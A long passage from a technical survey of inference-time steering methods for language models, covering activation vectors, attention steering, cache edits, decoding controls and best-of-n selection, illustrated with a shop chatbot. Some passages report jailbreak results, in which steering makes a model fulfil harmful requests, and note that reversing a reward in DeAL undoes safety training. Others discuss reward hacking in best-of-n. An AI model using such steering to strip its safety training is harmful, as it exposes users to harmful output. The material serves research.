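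Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, the same Llama 2 model, and seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven prompt styles had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best, but steering moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so the behaviour mattered far more than the prompt style.

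More training data is unlikely to solve the problem. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between random samples, but those made from 200 or more were nearly identical. So the vectors for the hard behaviours had settled on a stable direction, and it still failed on many questions.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a vector would work. One is how closely the differences within the pairs agree with the final vector. In the worked example, their cosines with v are 0.45 and 0.89, so the agreement is mediocre. The other is how cleanly the two kinds of activations separate along v. Multiplying each activation by v gives 5 and 7 for the polite answers and 3 and −1 for the curt ones, so they don't overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer study, also found both to be statistically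 significant predictors. The shop can calculate both properties before it steers.

Poor agreement can also explain a reversal. Suppose that for questions about refunds, the difference between a polite and a curt answer is (2, −2). The shop's vector (1, 2) points partly away from this, since their dot product is 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2. Adding it would make replies about refunds less polite, even though it helps with the other questions. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that in one head, a second direction at right angles to the best one still separated true from false answers better than chance.

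Steering can also fail for a whole behaviour. In Panickssery and colleagues' test of the 13B Llama 2 model without a system prompt, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 before steering. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60. The test used 50 questions, so the second drop may be noise, but adding the vector should have raised the probability.

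Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and early 2024. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering on summaries written by 13 newer models. On average, steering shifted topic, sentiment and readability in the intended direction, but strong steering damaged the text. Toxicity barely changed until steering was strong enough to damage the text, probably because of the models' safety training. Averages like these are encouraging for a goal such as politeness, but they can hide replies that become ruder. The shop should count those replies as well as checking that the average improves.

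CAST's gate detects kinds of prompts rather than prompts on which the vector will backfire, and it makes its own mistakes. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. In a Llama model, the activations for most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports the opposite error, especially in a small Gemma model, where the gate often stayed closed and toxicity fell only a little. Both papers propose rival methods, so there was little incentive to tune CAST as carefully. *PatchBench* (2026) tests the gate more fairly because it uses the same refusal vector at the same strength for plain steering and CAST.

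A gate could instead predict whether steering will succeed. The classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* makes this prediction, but as a gate it would let through many failures and block some successes.

Training the vector improves reliability more, though the gain depends on the behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues' method produced the wanted sentiment in 63% of outputs, compared with 46% for CAA. It made the model write false statements in 34% of cases, compared with 31% for ITI. He and colleagues found that the features for sentiment were more concentrated than those for truthfulness, which may be why training helped much less with truthfulness.

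## State controls: changing attention

If the words "Answer politely" in the system prompt have little effect on the model's replies, the shop can raise the attention weights on those words instead of adding a vector to the residual stream.

PASTA, introduced by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, does this for any span that a user marks. They compare the mark to bold type, which shows human readers what matters. At selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the span by a small factor c and then renormalises:

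α'ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ / Cᵢ if token j is in the marked span

α'ᵢⱼ = c · αᵢⱼ / Cᵢ if it is not

Cᵢ is the sum of the scaled weights, so dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 0.1 of its attention to the instruction and 0.9 to the rest of the prompt. With c = 0.1, the rest shrinks to 0.09, and the instruction's share becomes 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. Multiplying the instruction's weight by 10 instead would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues set c to 0.01, which raises the share to 0.92. The weights within the instruction keep their proportions, so a head that gave "politely" twice as much attention as "Answer" still does.

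### Choosing the heads

Attention heads differ in what they contribute, and steering all of them in LLaMA-7B gave worse results on one task than not steering at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks, and ranked the heads on each task by how well the model performed. PASTA steers only the heads that rank in the top k on every task. In LLaMA-7B, a k of 400 left 53 heads and a k of 500 left 86, and PASTA worked best with 50 to 100 heads. Testing all 1,024 heads on 4,000 examples takes about four million runs, but the search is done only once per model.

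In two tasks, the marked span was an instruction, either to give a person's occupation in JSON (a structured data format) or to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In a third, it was a new fact that contradicted an older one in the same prompt. The table gives percentages for LLaMA-7B. The last two columns differ in whether the search for heads included the task being tested.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Three examples in the prompt | PASTA, heads from other tasks | PASTA, heads from all four tasks |
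|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Right occupation in the JSON | 54.9 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| New fact more probable than old | 58.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

The gains are large, but the second row shows a side effect. With heads from other tasks, the model produced valid JSON more often and the right occupation less often than with a plain prompt. An older model, GPT-J, did even worse. With heads from all four tasks, 91.5% of its outputs were valid JSON, but only 18.6% contained the right occupation, down from 25.1% before steering. The occupation comes from the part of the prompt that PASTA makes the model attend to less.

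Emphasizing the instruction with asterisks lowered LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON to 18.6%. Newer models handle such marks better. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that asterisks raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at naming occupations from 85.2% to 90.9%, while PASTA raised it to 88.5%. On the pronoun task, PASTA lowered the same model's score from 98.4 to 91.0. The shop should therefore try asterisks before looking for attention heads to steer.

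### How hard to push

Miehling and colleagues tested how PASTA's effects on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct change as its strength increases. The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "Do not use any commas". They used PASTA to emphasise the instructions at strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the model wrote ten replies to each prompt at each strength. They scored how well the replies followed the instructions and used a reward model to score their quality.

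These strengths are above 1, so they apparently multiply the attention to the marked text. In the worked example, strengths of 10, 15 and 30 would raise the instruction's share from 0.1 to 0.53, 0.63 and 0.77 respectively. The best range was about 10 to 15. Beyond it, quality declined further and the model also followed the instructions less well, perhaps because a reply needs the rest of the prompt too. For example, a model can't write a 500-word invitation to a meeting if it gives little attention to what the meeting is about. The test covered one small model with one fixed choice of heads, so the shop shouldn't treat 10 to 15 as a general recommendation.

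A fixed strength also applies the same boost when a head already gives the instruction plenty of attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) avoids this with SpotLight, a method that sets a target share of attention for the marked span. At every step, SpotLight measures the share ψ that each head gives to the span. If ψ is below the target, it multiplies the span's weights by target/ψ and renormalises. With a target of 0.3 and a share of 0.1, the factor is 3, and the new share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, slightly below the target because of the renormalisation. A head that already gives the span 0.4 is left unchanged.

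Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 0.1 for all models and tasks and steered every head, so they didn't need a search. Steering every head with PASTA had harmed LLaMA-7B, probably because PASTA changes attention more than SpotLight does. If a head gives the emphasized text 0.1 of its attention, PASTA raises that to 0.92, while SpotLight with this target would leave it unchanged.

SpotLight was tested on IFEval by measuring the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction. Across seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, it raised this share by an average of 26% relative to no steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 42% without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. In five-turn conversations, accuracy dropped by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. When the marked text was an instruction to refuse harmful requests, PASTA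 made two of the models refuse every harmless request as well. SpotLight left the answers to harmless requests largely intact, but raising its target made the models refuse more of these requests.

Instruction Attention Boosting (InstABoost) is a simpler method that adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. This multiplies their weights by eᴮ before renormalisation. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) shows that PASTA and SpotLight can also be written as adding a number to the scores of some tokens. The three methods differ only in which tokens and heads receive the number and how they set it.

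Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives the average success rate for each type of task. The aim of the "jailbreak" tasks is to make the model fulfil harmful requests. For each type, the last row shows the best result from six vector methods, one of which adds a random vector.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Questions | Toxicity |
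|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| PASTA | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SpotLight | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| InstABoost | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best vector method | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

InstABoost is the most consistent of these methods, but for questions and toxicity it did no better than the instruction alone. The random vector scored 0.83 for jailbreaks, so success there may show how easily a disturbance breaks the model's safety training more than how well a method steers.

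When steering vectors were too strong, they made the text repetitive, while overly strong attention steering tended to keep it fluent but could take it off the subject. With an instruction to sound sad and a SpotLight target of 0.4, the model answered "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness and never mentioned art. In the shop example, a similar failure would be a charming reply that left out the delivery date. With InstABoost, the model stayed on the subject even at strengths near the top of the method's range.

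### What the prompt must already contain

All these methods change how much the model draws on text that is already in its input. If the shop's prompt doesn't mention tone, changing the attention weights can't supply the missing instruction, but a steering vector for politeness would still work. However, a marked span can be as specific as "The parcel will arrive on Thursday", and nobody would calculate a steering vector for that. If an older message in the conversation gives a different date, the shop can mark the new date, much as in the test with contradictory facts.

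Choosing the span to emphasize is easy for a fixed system prompt and harder for a long document. AutoPASTA, from *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), automates the choice by prompting the model to identify the key information for a question and matching its output to a sentence in the text. It then steers attention to that sentence while the model answers. If the model picks the wrong sentence, the steering will presumably reinforce the mistake.

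Emphasis also has to be selective. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer to a question. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of such a text. Emphasising the middle passages with SEKA, a method Li and colleagues developed, considerably improved results there, but emphasising all 30 slightly worsened the problem.

### Steering without the attention weights

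PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost need access to the attention computation while the model runs, but the usual fast implementations, such as FlashAttention, process the prompt in blocks and never store the full table of attention weights. For a prompt of 4,362 tokens, that table would have about 19 million entries per head. IBM's toolkit therefore switches to a slower implementation for PASTA. On prompts of about this length, Li and colleagues found that PASTA increased the time per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds. For a batch of ten prompts, peak memory rose from 28 to 51 gigabytes.

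SEKA (spectral editing key amplification) gets around this by changing the keys from which the model computes the weights. For each marked token, it replaces the key k with

k' = k + gPk

The matrix P keeps only the part of k that lies along certain directions, and g is the steering strength. Suppose the query is (1, 1), the key is (2, 1), P keeps only the first number, and g is 0.5. The key becomes (3, 1), and its dot product with the query rises from 3 to 4. The score is the dot product divided by √2, so it rises by 0.71, which roughly doubles the token's weight before renormalisation.

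Li and colleagues find the directions by running the model on each passage by itself, with a relevant question, and with an irrelevant question, then comparing the keys for the same words. They use a singular value decomposition to extract the directions most closely tied to relevance. The full method averages the edit along these directions with a second edit based on the irrelevant questions. SEKA steers only the heads whose keys differ clearly between relevant and irrelevant questions, so it doesn't need a trial run for each head.

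On the test with contradictory facts, SEKA raised Qwen3-8B's preference for the new fact from 39.0% to 99.1%, compared with 92.7% for PASTA. It added only 0.03 seconds per prompt. The contribution of the learned directions varies by model. Random directions at the same heads reached 96.1% in Qwen3-8B but only 63.1% in Gemma3-12B, where the learned ones reached 98.9%. A variant called AdaSEKA mixes four sets of directions to suit each prompt and adds 0.27 seconds.

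### Editing the cache once

A single edit to the prompt's keys and values in the key-value cache affects the whole reply. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this for conflicts between instructions, as when a customer writes "Skip the pleasantries" to a model whose system prompt demands politeness. Their method, V-Steer, works as follows:

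1. The model processes the prompt once, which fills the cache and gives the most probable first token of the reply.
2. For every head, V-Steer calculates how much each of the two instructions contributes to that token's logit.
3. Where the customer's instruction contributes more by a set margin, V-Steer multiplies the cached values of the shop's instruction by a factor above 1 and those of the customer's by a factor below 1.
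4. The model writes the reply from the edited cache.

A head's output is the sum of the values times their attention weights, so multiplying a value by 5 has the same effect on that sum as multiplying its weight by 5. If the instruction's weight is 0.1, V-Steer makes it count as 0.5. V-Steer doesn't renormalise, so text outside the two instructions keeps its full contribution, which PASTA would have reduced.

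In a test with conflicting system and user instructions, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt in 4.9% of cases. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 31.7%, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0%. V-Steer chooses attention heads based only on the first token of the reply. That token is informative when the conflict is about answering in English or French, but it may be less informative about whether the reply will be polite.

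Cache edits that add a vector, instead of rescaling what is already cached, can also supply a behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, wanted models to reason step by step without being told to. They wrote pairs of prompts whose examples differed only in whether the answers included the reasoning, and averaged the differences between the keys and values at the last token. They then scaled these averages and added them to the cached keys and values at the end of a new prompt. This method is close to CAA, but it adds the vectors only once. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) applied similar vectors to the cached values alone and found that steering the middle third of the layers worked as well as steering all of them.

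On difficult maths problems, the one-time edit raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, whereas the prompt "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 62.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, two of six smaller models got slightly worse and the other four gained less than one point. Belitsky and colleagues report that generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while CAA took about 15. But steered replies were longer, averaging 297 tokens instead of 156 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a user would still wait longer for a complete answer.

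## Output controls: changing how text is decoded

An output control changes how the support model's logits become text. The shop can forbid some tokens, or use a second model to make others more probable. It can also use a reward model to score each candidate token by the reply it is likely to lead to, or generate several complete replies with the support model and send only the best one.

### Restricting the allowed tokens

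A constraint sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. In the example "So long and thanks for", banning "all" lowers its probability from 0.44 to zero. The other three tokens keep their relative proportions and rise from 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14.

The set of forbidden tokens can change at every step. If the reply has to be valid JSON, a program can allow only tokens that keep the text valid. It can track the text with an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A finite-state automaton is enough for simple patterns such as dates, but nested brackets require a push-down automaton, which also records which brackets are still open. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) cites several methods that use each type.

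A grammar can guarantee the form of a reply but not its content. In PASTA's tests, a grammar would have produced valid JSON every time, but the occupation inside could still have been wrong. Constraints also do little to make a reply polite. The support model's curt reply contains no rude words to ban, and nobody can write a grammar that accepts all polite sentences and no others.

### Reweighting the candidates

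A softer control keeps all the candidates but changes their probabilities. If r is a reward for each candidate token and β is the steering strength, the new probabilities are

p'(token) = p(token) · exp(β r(token)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates. Suppose the support model is about to choose the first word of its reply from three candidates, and β is 2.

| Token | p | r | exp(2r) | p · exp(2r) | p' |
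|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| Unfortunately | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The rule is equivalent to adding βr to each logit. Only differences between rewards matter, because a reward that is the same for every token cancels out.

Three methods from 2021 get the reward from additional trained models. FUDGE uses a classifier that takes the text so far plus a candidate token and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the wanted property. By Bayes' rule, multiplying p by this probability gives the distribution of the next token in texts with that property. This is the rule above with β = 1 and r equal to the logarithm of the classifier's probability. GeDi gets a similar probability from a language model trained on labelled text, by comparing how likely the text is under the wanted label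 and under its opposite. DExperts trains one model on wanted text and another on unwanted text, and uses the difference between their logits as the reward.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the additional model with a table of word statistics. Its method, SWAI, counts how often each token occurs in texts with the wanted style and in other texts. If "grateful" occurs 40 times in 100,000 tokens of polite text and 10 times in 100,000 tokens of other text, its log-odds ratio is about log 4 = 1.39. SWAI divides this by an estimated standard error, √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35, which gives a score of 3.9. A rarer token with counts of 4 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 1.2, because a difference between such small counts could be due to chance. The published formula also smooths the counts. At each decoding step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable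 tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 before renormalisation.

An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write at three reading levels and three levels of politeness, and GPT-4o judged the level of each text. The text matched the target reading level 84.5% of the time with SWAI and 37.1% with a prompt. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%, but perplexity rose from 18.6 to 25.9. The comparison favors SWAI because the model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was unlikely to follow a prompt. The rival methods may also have been poorly set up, since GeDi reached the right level of politeness only 22.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

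An and colleagues' tests with altered tables are more convincing. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 points, and using the table for advanced texts to write elementary ones lowered it from 91.7% to 9.5%. So the effect comes from the statistics and not just from disturbing the logits. Accuracy also depends on the size of the bonus. For reading level, it was 64.7% with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. A table also ignores context, so it gives "please" the same score in "Please let us know" and "Please stop writing to us".

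### Turning up the system prompt

Contrastive decoding gets its reward by comparing two sets of logits. The original version, from 2023, compares a strong model with a weak one in order to suppress generic text. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the system prompt they want it to follow and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference:

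z' = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

Suppose that with "Answer politely" in the system prompt, "Sorry" has a logit of 1.0 and "Your" has 1.5, while with the default prompt they have 0.0 and 1.7. The instruction raises the logit of "Sorry", but "Your" is still ahead. With α = 1, "Sorry" rises to 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and "Your" falls to 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. With α = 0, the model follows the prompt as usual. The shop can adjust the strength of an instruction continuously by changing α.

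Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On IFEval, α = 1 improved accuracy in all five. They report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the gains in their results average only 3.1, and more than half of the total comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 8.5. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than without amplification. The method also made a Qwen model less sensitive to wording. Across five wordings of the same instructions, its accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% with α = 1.

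In another test, models were told to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last column, the default prompt is replaced with one that describes the unwanted behaviour of answering every question regardless of role.

| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3, explicit negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic questions accepted | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 | 96.2 |
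| Off-topic questions refused | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 | 62.8 |
| Disguised off-topic questions refused | 1.4 | 15.4 | 30.4 | 4.8 |

With the default prompt, all five models accepted fewer on-topic questions, although Dong and colleagues write that the models kept accepting them. The explicit negative prompt largely prevents this drop but misses nearly all the disguised questions.

The gains were largest for instructions that conflict with the model's training. Qwen2.5 14B solved 91% of maths problems even when told to act as a weak student, but at α = 2 it solved 11%. Its accuracy as a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. The difference between the two sets of logits contains everything that the prompt changes, so if "Answer politely" also makes replies longer, a higher α will probably make them longer still.

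### Scoring text before it is finished

Reward-guided decoding needs to score unfinished text, but most reward models score complete texts. "Your order is delayed" could end there, or it could continue with "and we are very sorry about that". A fair reward for the unfinished sentence would have to account for every possible continuation and its probability. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that calculating this exactly is impractical because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens already allows 900 million two-token continuations.

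*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, and estimates this reward by sampling a limited number of continuations. If three out of four reach the correct answer, the estimate is 0.75, but with so few samples the true value could be very different.

Scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model takes less compute but is unreliable. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a text cut off in the middle of a word can get a low score even if it is better than the alternatives. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that in responses longer than 128 tokens, the score after a third of the text had little correlation with the final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found a stronger correlation on 50 prompts, 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after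 the third. But the correlation has to approach 1 as the text nears completion, and a control has the most influence at the start, where the score is least informative.

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) deals with the problem in training. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, start with texts that people have rated for a property such as toxicity, and train a small reward model to predict the rating of the whole text after every token. For a text of l tokens with rating r̂ and predictions r₁ to rₗ, the loss is

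L = [1·(r₁ − r̂)² + 2·(r₂ − r̂)² + … + l·(rₗ − r̂)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Later predictions are weighted more heavily because they are based on more text. When many training texts start the same way but have different ratings, the reward model minimizes the squared error by predicting their average rating. These averages come from the training texts, however, and the support model may continue the same beginning differently.

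At each decoding step, RAD takes the k most probable next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and applies the reweighting rule. Deng and Raffel tested it on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was toxic, with k = 20 for RAD.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
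|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

At β = 100, RAD produced less toxic text than either older method and kept it far more fluent. The continuations had at most 20 tokens, though, so the reward model only had to predict toxicity a short distance ahead. RAD also worked less well on LLaMA 65B, where β = 100 only lowered the figure from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model's scores were distorted because it splits text into tokens differently from LLaMA. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the language model.

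Decoding-time alignment (DeAL), the method of Huang and colleagues, avoids scoring very short fragments by looking ahead. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the k most probable next tokens (5 or 10 in two of the experiments).
2. For each one, the language model writes a trial continuation of up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding.
3. A function h scores the text including the trial continuation. It can be a reward model or a simple check, for example of the number of words.
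4. DeAL keeps the token with the highest value of log P + λh, where P is the probability of the text up to that token and λ is the steering strength.

Suppose "Your" has probability 0.6 and leads to the curt reply, with h = 0.2, while "Sorry" has probability 0.1 and leads to a polite one, with h = 0.9. With λ = 3, "Your" scores −0.51 + 0.6 = 0.09 and "Sorry" scores −2.30 + 2.7 = 0.40, so DeAL picks "Sorry". With λ = 2, it would pick "Your". Exponentiating the formula gives P · exp(λh), the same product that the reweighting rule uses, but DeAL picks the token with the highest value instead of sampling.

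DeAL can only choose among the model's most probable tokens. When Huang and colleagues asked Falcon-7B-instruct for a summary of at most ten words, it complied in 16% of cases. Adding DeAL raised this to 73%. With DeAL but no length limit in the prompt, it complied in 44%, and the share of summaries that were faithful to the source fell from 79% to 48%. Without the instruction, the model tended toward longer summaries, so its five most probable tokens seldom led to a good short one. The shop should therefore keep "Answer politely" in the prompt even if it also steers the decoding.

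A second experiment used reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness with another 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentages of replies that people judged harmless or helpful.

| Method | Harmless replies to malicious questions | Helpful replies to requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43 | 33 |
| Safety prompt | 63 | 60 |
| DeAL, reward for harmlessness | 100 | 23 |
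| DeAL, reward for helpfulness | 20 | 77 |
| DeAL, reward for both | 100 | 67 |

Using either reward alone improved its own target but worsened the other. Huang and colleagues warn that anyone with full access to the logits can also use the method to undo a model's safety training. Reversing a reward did this in all four examples they tried.

IBM's toolkit includes RAD, DeAL, self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA) and Thinking Intervention. The last two are harder to place in a single class.

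### Choosing among finished replies

Best-of-n avoids the problem of unfinished text. The support model writes n complete replies to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the shop sends the one with the highest score. The method doesn't require access to the logits, so it works even with a service that returns only text. If one reply in ten is polite and the reward model always recognises it, the shop has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of sending a polite reply when n is ten.

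The weakness is that the reward model has no influence until the replies are complete. If the model almost never apologises, twenty samples may all be curt, whereas RAD or DeAL could have favoured "Sorry" as the first word. In the DeAL experiment, choosing the most harmless of several finished replies yielded harmless replies to 40% of malicious questions, no better than without steering. Huang and colleagues conclude that good candidates are harder to find late in the process.

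### When the reward model is wrong

Every reward model makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring reply tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose that 89 of every 100 replies are curt, 10 are polite and useful, and 1 gushes with apologies but leaves out the delivery date. The reward model correctly scores the useful replies above the curt ones but scores the gushing reply highest. The shop then sends a useful reply only if the n sampled replies include at least one useful reply and no gushing one, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ. The average reward of the chosen reply keeps rising with n, but the probability of sending a useful one rises only at first. It is 10% for n = 1 and 33% for n = 4, peaks at 73% for n = 23, then falls to 37% for n = 100 and below 1% for n = 512.

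This is over-optimisation, often called reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model trained on human preferences. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that with more samples, the selected reply is more often unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

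Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. They give a proof that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stricter. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single peak would be easy to find, but the result seems to need a further condition. If one reply in 10,000 were excellent and scored even higher than the gushing ones, the shop's success rate would have two turning points, because it would rise, fall, and then rise again as n went into the thousands.

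One remedy is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the highest score. It draws one of the n candidate replies at random, with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reply's reward. With a very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely. For three replies with rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 and λ = 2, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.61 and 0.27. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each decision. Moderate values of λ often improved the outcome, but the benefit was modest because no single value was best for both measures under every type of error.

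Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random, so its only setting is the average number. If rewards are evenly distributed, it comes very close to the ideal distribution for RLHF. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for any of the three methods, but it needs examples with true ratings as well as reward scores, so the shop's service staff would have to rate a sample of replies by hand.

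Other remedies target unusual replies. One earlier method keeps the selected replies close to the model's normal distribution, but Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it penalises good and bad surprises alike. Their own method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical replies. A large prediction error indicates an unusual reply, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward:

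r' = r − λ · (prediction error)

On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 samples. On the varied reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual reply worked better there, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 samples. The reward model apparently did more harm than good on those tasks, and no moderate penalty could fully compensate. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) improves the reward model itself by training it to score partial and complete texts consistently. That should help guided decoding in particular, where a misleading score can affect the choice of every token.

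## Methods that fit more than one class, and equivalences between classes

IBM's toolkit lists SASA and Thinking Intervention as output controls, although SASA reads the model's activations and Thinking Intervention inserts text. Soft prompts and self-consistency are just as hard to classify. For each method, the requirements for control, persistence and access either imply different classes or allow two classes.

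### Soft prompts and prefix tuning

A soft prompt uses trained vectors in place of the embeddings of words such as "Answer politely". Prefix tuning also supplies trained vectors for the same positions in every later layer, where the model would otherwise compute its own. Both leave the model's weights unchanged.

IBM lists both as structural controls. They meet the control requirement only if the trained vectors count as added modules. *Probing via Prompting*, a 2022 paper, supports this reading by citing an argument that prefix tuning is a form of adapter, a small trained module inside the network. The access requirement also favours the structural class, because training the vectors requires gradients and using them requires bypassing the tokenizer. Persistence is less clear, because the shop can delete the vectors and get the base model back, as if it had deleted a sentence from the system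 prompt. But the same is true of a LoRA module that the shop stores separately, so this alone doesn't make soft prompts an input control.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, rank text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes by what they can express. Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made from the embeddings of its tokens. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made from the vectors that the model would compute from it in each layer. Neither statement holds in reverse. When the researchers gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single trained vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and there may be many more.

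A prefix still influences the customer's question only through attention, just as a prompt does. Suppose that an attention head produces the output t from the question alone. A prefix vector s adds one more term to the softmax and takes a share a of the attention. All the other attention weights shrink by the factor 1 − a, so the new output is

t' = (1 − a)t + a·W_V s

where W_V is the head's value matrix. If the head gave "order" 0.6 of its attention and "Monday" 0.3, and the prefix takes half, they now get 0.3 and 0.15. The ratio is still two to one. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can't change the relative attention within the question and can only add a bias in a constant direction, here W_V s. Full fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, so it could make the head prefer "Monday".

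This argument applies to one attention layer with fixed inputs. Because t' differs from t, the next layer receives different inputs, and its attention within the question may change. The limit still matters in practice. Petrov and colleagues found that prefix tuning can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a completely new task, even when fine-tuning the same number of parameters can.

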